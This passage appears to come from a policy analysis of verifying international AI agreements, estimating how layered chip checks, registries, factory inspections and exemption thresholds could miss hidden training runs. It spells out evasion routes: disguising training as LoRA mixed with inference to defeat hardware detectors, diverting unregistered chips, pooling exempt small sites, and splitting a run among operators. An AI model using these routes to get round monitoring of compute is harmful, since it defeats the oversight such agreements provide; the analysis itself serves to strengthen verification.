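Suppose instead that half of each check's misses, or 10% of all violations, have a shared cause. Both checks then miss that 10%, plus about 1% for separate reasons, for a total of about 11%. A third check with the same weakness reduces the total only to about 10.1%, and adding more such checks can never bring it below 10%.

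The technical layers share several weaknesses. Taps and sensors cover only chips on the list, and both may rely on the same trusted cluster to analyze their data. An evader who knows about both checks will also look for a disguise that defeats both. Such a disguise may well exist, because LoRA mixed with inference was the hardest case for both the detector that used the chip's counters and the one that used its supply current.

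A human source and a technical check are more likely to fail for different reasons than two technical checks are. Technical checks can also make human sources more effective, because defeating a chip's security may require hardware specialists and technicians who would not otherwise have known about the violation. If 20 extra people are involved and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 33%. The claim that layers multiply an evader's difficulty is therefore most convincing when the layers combine technical and human evidence.

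More layers also mean more false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 2% of honest operators, together they could flag up to 4%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends responding in stages, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary pause.

### Undeclared and exempt chips

*Part III* of a series on flexHEG (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several ways in which a violator could get chips outside the system, including secret manufacture, stockpiling and diversion from known data centers. The amount of training a violator could hide depends on how many chips are missing from the registry, regardless of how many exist in the world. At the speed assumed above, 79 missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a forecast that NVIDIA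 would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If a registry missed 1% of 2 million chips, the missing 20,000 could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centers. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, while distributed training lets many scattered sites work together on one training run. Aarne and Petrie would add cameras and resident inspectors at the factories, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for violations too.

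Inspectors would also test about one in 1,000 finished chips for tampering. If a violator had altered 1,000 chips, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Testing three in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%. But these tests can't find altered chips that never reach the inspectors, and Aarne and Petrie note that even a few compromised chips would allow forbidden fine-tuning.

Exemptions add to the gap. Scher and Thiergart consider excluding sites with few chips, but warn that sites with around 5,000 each could train a model together. One such site has as much capacity as the 5% remainder in the earlier example, and two could exceed 10²⁶ operations in a year. MIRI's draft allows groups of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and even five of these could together reach 10²⁴ operations in a year. The verifier could monitor smaller sites, but this would require more inspections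 and be more intrusive.

Training spread across thousands of consumer devices would be even harder to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that such training would undermine the technical layers if it worked well, but that it would probably involve many accomplices who might reveal it.

### Runs divided among operators

Ten operators could each pass their own audit and still complete a forbidden run together. If each has 100,000 chips and leaves 1% of their capacity unexplained, that allows about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations per operator, or 1.3 × 10²⁶ in total. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained capacity of all operators. To rule out a shared run of 10²⁶ operations, it would have to account for more than 99.2% of their combined capacity.

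*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a safety margin for a similar problem, in which an evader combines hidden work on known chips with work on unknown ones. If the verifier sets the detection threshold for each at half the overall limit, undetected work of both kinds can't add up to more than the limit.

The operators would also have to exchange gradients or weights. Bandwidth limits would slow this exchange, and traffic fingerprints would make it harder to hide. However, a leak of 40 megabits per second could carry a 70-billion-parameter model's 140 gigabytes of weights in about eight hours, which might be fast enough for sites that rarely need to communicate.
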